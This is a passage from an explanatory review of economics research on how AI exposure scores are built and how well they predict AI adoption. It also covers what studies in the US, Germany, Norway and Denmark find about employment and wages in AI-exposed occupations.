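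*The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 working paper, departs further from the weighted sum. It covers nine domains, including language, problem-solving, social interaction, vision and manipulation. In each domain, the OECD compares the level an occupation requires with the level current AI systems have reached. A smaller gap means higher exposure. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative support had the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales.

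Food preparation would not normally rank near the top of a list that gives the most weight to language abilities. The results probably differ because a weighted sum is high when AI is good at what matters most in a job, whereas a gap can also be small because the job doesn't demand a very high level of anything. The OECD measure also includes robotics, which the language-model ratings leave out. The two approaches can therefore produce different results for an occupation even if both assess AI correctly.

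Bick and colleagues measured workers' use of AI instead of AI's capability. In four survey waves between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed US workers the ten most important O\*NET activities for their occupation. The workers selected the ones they performed, and then those for which they regularly used generative AI. Each task's adoption rate is the share of the people doing it who use AI for it. The rate was about 61% for reading documents to gather technical information and zero for driving trucks or other vehicles at work.

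By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. More than 80% of detailed occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but no task had a rate above 70%. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". They consider their figures a lower bound, because people may not notice AI built into other software.

Chatbot logs are another source of data on AI use. *Working with AI* (2025) classified conversations with Microsoft's Copilot by the work activity that the user wanted help with. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with this dataset and similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. The logs rarely reveal the user's occupation, so classifiers tend to choose generic labels. They put more than 15% of the OpenAI conversations under "edit written materials or documents", an activity that O\*NET lists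 for the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit do it as part of another task, such as preparing a report. This is a good reason not to rank occupations using chat logs, although the logs may still be useful for counting basic activities such as writing.

### Do the scores predict adoption?

*Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026, IZA Discussion Paper 18515) compared five exposure measures with the technology that Danish firms actually used, drawing on Statistics Denmark's 2023 and 2024 surveys of private firms with at least five employees. Firms counted as adopters if they used machine learning, natural language processing, machine vision or voice recognition.

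They calculated each firm's exposure from its staff's occupations in 2015, so that later AI adoption could not have influenced the staffing. They then estimated how the probability of adoption varied with exposure among 2,799 firms, comparing firms in the same sector and province and controlling for size, revenue, age, foreign ownership, trade, the share of blue-collar workers, and exposure to software and robots.

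The coefficients below show the change in the probability of adoption for a firm with one standard deviation more exposure. For DAIOE, the change is 8.9 percentage points. The intervals are calculated from the standard errors.

| Exposure measure | Coefficient | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval | R² of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIOE | 0.089 | 0.032 | 0.026 to 0.152 | 0.214 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021 | 0.069 | 0.038 | −0.005 to 0.143 | 0.211 |
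| Language-model ratings, 2023 | 0.038 | 0.026 | −0.013 to 0.089 | 0.210 |
| Webb's patent measure | 0.007 | 0.020 | −0.032 to 0.046 | 0.208 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018 | −0.028 | 0.018 | −0.063 to 0.007 | 0.210 |

Pulito and colleagues concluded that benchmark-based measures outperform measures based on patents or language models. The evidence that DAIOE predicts adoption is fairly good, and its coefficient would remain significant at the 5% level after a correction for testing five measures. The evidence for the ranking is much weaker. DAIOE's lead over the 2021 Felten index is 2 points, less than the standard error of either estimate. Its lead over the language-model ratings is 5 points, with a standard error of about 4 if the two estimates were independent. The estimates come from the same firms, so this is only a rough guide, but it doesn't show a clear difference among the top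 three measures. DAIOE's advantage over Webb's measure and the 2018 Felten index is more convincing. The 2018 index is also based on benchmarks but has the lowest coefficient of all, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion very well.

The models also explain almost the same share of the variation in adoption, between 20.8% and 21.4%, whichever exposure measure they use. Sector, province and the other controls account for most of that share.

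Unlike the other tests, Pulito and colleagues' test of DAIOE also used the change in each occupation's score between 2015 and 2022. It is therefore unclear how much of DAIOE's advantage comes from better information about AI and how much from measuring recent change. Three of the four authors helped to create DAIOE, so a test by other researchers would be valuable.

The authors also tested whether the scores predicted the use of robots or other advanced technologies, which would suggest that the scores merely identify firms that tend to adopt new technology. They reported no such predictive power, and the 2018 Felten index had a significant negative association with robot use. DAIOE's coefficient for the group of other technologies was 0.041, with a standard error of 0.029. This isn't significant, but it is nearly half the size of the AI coefficient, so the test does not fully rule out that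 possibility.

The choice of outcome probably put the language-model ratings at a disadvantage. The test leaves out generative AI, which the survey asked about only in 2024, when about half of firms said they used it. Language processing counts toward adoption, but so do machine vision and voice recognition, which the ratings were not designed to capture. The researchers also treated the 23% of firms that did not know whether they used any of the four technologies as non-adopters.

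Bick and colleagues ran a second test, using adoption of generative AI as the outcome. Across US occupations, the 2021 Felten index on its own explained 53% of the variation in adoption rates, compared with 50% for ζ, 40% for β, 23% for Webb's measure and 5% for α. They did not test DAIOE. These percentages are not comparable with the Danish ones, which concern firms and include controls, but the ranking is still informative. Webb's measure again did worse than the 2021 Felten index, while the language-model ratings did very well or very badly depending on the value given to E2 tasks. This is most likely because many of the tools that raters had only imagined in 2023 were on the market by 2025. In Denmark, by contrast, the short-term and longer-term versions of the ratings performed about equally.

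Even ζ makes some large errors. It predicts that 54% of receptionists and information clerks use generative AI, but only 8% do. For customer service representatives, it predicts 61% and the actual figure is 30%. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidential data, compliance rules and standardized procedures limit clerical workers' use of AI, and that these workers may also have weaker technology skills or less to gain from it. The largest error in the other direction is for construction equipment operators, where ζ predicts 20% and the actual figure is 61%. This gap may partly reflect sampling error, because the survey included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and a rate of 60% among 20 people has a standard error of about 11 points.

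The scores are less useful for predicting whether an individual worker uses AI. A worker's detailed occupation explains about 18% of the variation in who uses generative AI at work, and ζ and the 2021 Felten index each explain slightly less than half of that. For single tasks, the task itself explains 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, and the task and the individual worker together explain 44%. Age, sex, race and education account for very little of the increase. Bick and colleagues think experience is part of the explanation, since people who have learned to use AI for one task tend to try it on others.

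## What happened to workers in exposed occupations, 2019 to 2026

Exposure scores predict fairly well which occupations use generative AI, but an occupation that uses it heavily may still gain jobs. In their 2019 IZA paper, Arntz and colleagues gave three reasons why employment may not fall where automation is technically possible. Firms may be slow to adopt the technology, workers can change what they do, and cheaper production can create new demand for labor.

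Firms often adopt new technology very slowly. About half of US manufacturing plants still had no electric power 30 years after the polyphase electrical system arrived. In a 2016 survey of German firms, 65% had invested nothing over the previous five years in the most advanced class of equipment, in which machines communicate directly and workers intervene only when something fails. Firms also have to reorganize work and find people who can run the machines.

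Once a firm adopts a technology, how its workers fare depends largely on whether they can switch tasks. Cash machines took over part of a bank teller's job, yet the number of US tellers rose as the machines spread, because tellers became more valuable for other work, such as serving small businesses. German workers who qualified just before computer-controlled cutting machines entered the apprenticeship curriculum were at a disadvantage, but only those who had to leave the occupation ended up worse off, presumably because the rest learned to use the machines on the job.

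Some displacement remains, but two effects work against it. Lower costs reduce prices, so customers buy more and may also spend some of the savings on other things. New technology also creates new tasks for people. In a hypothetical case where a machine cuts the labor needed per unit of output by 20%, employment falls unless output grows by at least 25% (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). If the price drops by 10%, customers must buy about 2.5% more for each 1% off the price to keep employment constant, or somewhat less if new tasks appear. Employment in two occupations with the same exposure score can therefore move in opposite directions, depending on how strongly customers respond to price.

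### Gains and losses within an occupation

In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (IZA Discussion Paper 18565), Freund and Mann (2026) model each occupation as a bundle of tasks and let workers differ in how good they are at each task. Workers tend to end up in the occupations they do relatively best. When a machine takes over one task, the remaining tasks matter more for a worker's output and pay, so the effect can differ between two people in the same occupation.

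Consider two office workers whose job is half information processing and half dealing with customers. Anna scores 110 at processing and 90 with customers, and Ben has the reverse scores. If pay follows the average score, both earn 100. Now AI takes over the processing, and pay depends only on work with customers. Anna drops to 90 and Ben rises to 110. If AI also makes the whole office 5% more productive, they earn 94.5 and 115.5. Anna still loses, though both had the same exposure score and the same starting salary. (The numbers are invented, and the full model also lets workers change occupations and wages adjust throughout the economy.)

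In an earlier version of the paper, Freund and Mann (2025) described this pattern in office and administrative work. In the model, specialists in information processing leave and take wage losses, while people who are good at coordination and customer contact stay and gain. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and spends the time on clients' aims and strategy instead. Whether a particular lawyer benefits depends on how good she is at strategy.

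Freund and Mann estimated how these skills are distributed among workers and used the result to project the wage effects of generative AI. In their projections, moderate exposure raises wages on average and high exposure lowers them, with wide differences within each occupation. A plausible reason is that moderately exposed workers keep most of the tasks they are good at and benefit from AI's help with the rest, whereas highly exposed workers keep few of those tasks. Social skills also become more valuable and analytical skills less so, and low earners gain more than high earners. These model projections show how exposure could affect wages, but they are not evidence that it has done so.

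### Germany before generative AI

Gathmann, Grimm and Winkler (2024) followed actual workers in *AI, Task Changes in Jobs, and Worker Reallocation*, IZA Discussion Paper 17554. The paper won an IZA prize for the best discussion paper of 2024 on an AI-related topic, according to LISER's *Award-winning Research on the Labour Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. Its task data end in 2018 and its career data in 2021, so it covers AI uses such as recognizing images and predicting machine breakdowns, but not tools like ChatGPT.

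The authors searched about 7 million documents from the European Patent Office and identified around 7,000 AI patents. They then linked each patent to the industries likely to use the invention, which are often not the industries that produced it. The exposure of industry j in year t is

AI(j,t) = Σₛ log(1 + patents(j,s))

where s runs from 1990 to t. The logarithm gives each additional patent in a given year less weight than the one before. Because this measure varies by industry, the authors could compare people in the same occupation whose industries differed in exposure.

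Three waves of a German survey (2006, 2012 and 2018) asked workers which of 17 tasks they did. One standard deviation more AI exposure lowered the share of abstract tasks in a worker's job by about 1 percentage point and raised the share of routine tasks by about the same amount. Workers became about 3 points less likely to gather information, investigate or document, and more likely to monitor machines and processes. Most of the change happened within occupations. Robots, by contrast, reduced routine tasks.

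The increase in "routine" work partly reflects the survey classification, which counts all monitoring of machines as routine. But the increase was concentrated among people who also worked with computers, and checking an algorithm's output does not necessarily involve following explicit rules. Gathmann and colleagues therefore call these tasks "high-level" routine tasks.

The employment and pay estimates come from a 2% sample of German social security records from 2004 to 2021. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced the time a person spent in employment over five years by about 0.5%, or roughly nine days for someone who would otherwise have worked throughout. It also raised the chance of moving to another employer by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 36%. Workers without a university degree lost about 2.5% of their earnings over the five years, whether or not they changed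 jobs. Graduates as a group saw no significant change, but those who stayed with their employer gained around 1.5%. They had also become much more likely to train and teach others, which may have protected them.

The graduates' gain is the least certain of these results because people tend to stay in jobs that are going well, and the authors call the comparison of movers and stayers suggestive. The exposure measure is also highest for makers of computers, consumer electronics and communication equipment. The authors controlled for trade and robots, but other changes in those industries could still affect the estimates. The losses among less-educated workers don't necessarily contradict Freund and Mann's projection that low earners will gain more, because generative AI takes over different tasks, many of them in better-paid office work.

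### Young workers in the United States

Research on generative AI has concentrated on young workers, since employers can cut hiring faster than they can cut existing staff. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data through June 2026 from ADP, a US payroll company. They sorted occupations into quintiles by the β version of the 2023 language-model ratings. Since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grown by about 10% in the other three.

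The widely quoted 19% is how far young workers' employment in the exposed occupations fell short of where it would have been had it kept pace with the less exposed occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of this shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since. Older workers had no comparable gap.

The gap opened through hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at an increasing rate, and base pay barely diverged. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to delegate whole tasks, and no similar decline appeared where people mostly use it as a collaborator. This fits an AI explanation, although chat logs are an unreliable way to rank occupations.

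Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a gap of 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed quintiles. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap, but they rule out some other explanations fairly convincingly. The gap hardly changes when they control for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates or drop computer occupations. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts it to 9 points, just short of significance at the 5% level. The 18-point estimate is too high if something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if the share of graduates is just another sign that AI can do the work, controlling for it removes part of AI's real effect.

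Exposed occupations had also diverged from the others before ChatGPT. Their relative employment rose by about 13 points by mid-2020, returned to its earlier level by late 2022, and then fell another 17 points. The authors argue that the end of a pandemic boom would not have pushed employment so far below its starting level. This is a good argument against explaining the fall as a simple return to normal, but not against explaining it by a different long-term trend in office work.

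### Norway, and why the results differ

*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl 2026, IZA Discussion Paper 18767) uses the monthly reports that every Norwegian employer must file. Between October 2022 and early 2026, private-sector employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed quintile of occupations and by 0.3% in the least exposed. The difference has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a true gap of almost 5 points in either direction.

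This result covers ages 21 to 60, so it should be compared with the US payroll data for all ages, not with the 19% for young Americans. The all-ages data also show only a mild difference.

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Hernæs and Kostøl |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of ADP client firms | All paid private-sector employees, excluding the self-employed |
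| Employment growth, all ages | 4% in the most exposed quintile, 6% overall | 0.1% in the most exposed quintile, 0.3% in the least exposed |
| Young workers | Ages 22 to 25 | Ages 21 to 30, with a separate test for 22 to 25 |
| Exposure groups compared, young workers | Top two quintiles with bottom three | Top quintile with bottom quintile |
| Controls in the main result for the young | None | Fixed differences between occupations, and monthly changes common to the age group |
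| Timing | Change from November 2022 to June 2026 | Average gap from November 2022 to February 2026, relative to the period before |
| Main result for the young | 19% shortfall | 2% relative gain, with a 95% interval from −2% to +7% |

Hernæs and Kostøl's abstract calls the Norwegian result for young workers "an imprecise zero", although its interval looks narrow. The interval is valid only if employment in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI, and their tests reject parallel movement even before ChatGPT. If they allow later deviations from parallel movement as large as the largest earlier one, the interval runs from a 38% loss to a 74% gain. The same allowance would probably widen the US intervals too, because employment in exposed occupations moved so much during the pandemic.

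The two studies probably differ mainly because of their samples. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than the typical US firm, and their occupations are more exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the payroll data with the Census Bureau's large national survey, the American Community Survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the survey, with an interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services, and disagreed most in education, health and public administration. Changes in the survey's weighting may explain some of the discrepancy, since unweighted counts give a gap of nearly 5 points. Either way, the national US figures up to 2024 are closer to Norway's than one would expect from the 19% figure.

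The wider Norwegian age group could also hide a good part of a US-sized effect, but not all of it. In the US regressions, the gap is 18 points at ages 22 to 25 and 5 points at ages 26 to 30. Pooling the two groups in equal numbers would give a gap of about 11 points.

Hernæs and Kostøl repeated the US design for ages 22 to 25 in Norway and found a different pattern. Employment in the most and least exposed occupations moved together until early 2025, then a gap opened that reached about 35 log points by February 2026, a shortfall of roughly 30%. An earlier version of the US study had found 15 log points with the same kind of model. The Norwegian gap averages only about 3 log points over the whole period because it opened late. For example, a gap that grew steadily from zero to 35 log points over the last 10 of 40 months would average little more than 4.

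Hernæs and Kostøl leave this result out of their abstract, and they have good reasons for caution. The estimate is very imprecise, with an interval for the average from −14% to +8%, and in this test too, employment was not moving in parallel before ChatGPT. The test also covers only large employers, because it includes only firms with at least 10 full-time workers in each of six age groups. A decline limited to such firms could appear here and in the ADP data even if young people were finding work at smaller companies. Still, the late gap makes it hard to cite Norway as clear evidence that young workers in exposed jobs are unaffected.

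The other differences between the US and Norwegian studies explain less of the contrast in their results. Both studies use the same exposure ratings, and the US gap is about as large between the top and bottom quintiles alone. Converting US occupation codes into Norwegian ones adds errors, which would tend to obscure a real gap. Education matters a lot for the US estimate, but the Norwegian model doesn't control for separate trends in graduate occupations either. Norway's strong employment protection should mainly shield people who already have jobs, and Hernæs and Kostøl found no clear pattern in hiring by exposure.

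Low adoption is not a good explanation either. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI on the job in 2025, the highest share in Europe, against an EU average of 15%. The article describes a separate study by Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, who used three methods and found no evidence that AI had made workers aged 22 to 25 particularly vulnerable. But their data end in March 2025, just before the gap in the other Norwegian study opened.

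### Adoption and employment across countries

Employment of young software developers fell by about 18% per head of population in Norway, similar to the fall of about 20% in an earlier version of the US study. Across all occupations, results from other Nordic countries are mixed. According to Hernæs and Kostøl's survey of this research, Swedish researchers found a gap of 5.5% among workers aged 22 to 25 by the first half of 2025 but attributed much of the wider decline to interest rates, while a Finnish study found no effect.

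In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard observed which workers had adopted chatbots. Early-career employment fell there much as it had in the United States, but workplace adoption did not explain the decline, and they could rule out effects on earnings of more than 2%. Data on adoption provide stronger evidence than a comparison of exposure scores, but they can miss people who were never hired and firms that lost business to competitors using AI.

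*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, IZA Discussion Paper 18521) reports surveys from early 2026 in which 43% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% in six European countries. The European rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. Differences in occupations, industries, firm size and demographics accounted for 55% of the gap between the US and Europe. Together with differences in whether employers encouraged workers to use AI, they accounted for nearly all of it.

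They also compared industries. In Europe, a 10-point higher adoption rate was associated with 2 to 5 points more productivity growth over periods ending in 2024, and the gains in the US were similar. They found no clear link between adoption and employment in either region. This pattern is what one would expect if extra demand or new tasks offset displacement, but they do not claim that AI caused the productivity growth.

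Industry totals are also too coarse to reveal a problem confined to young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the US payroll sample, and just over half of them worked in the two most exposed quintiles in November 2022. Even the 19% shortfall among them would amount to only about 1% of total employment, which ordinary differences between industries could easily hide.
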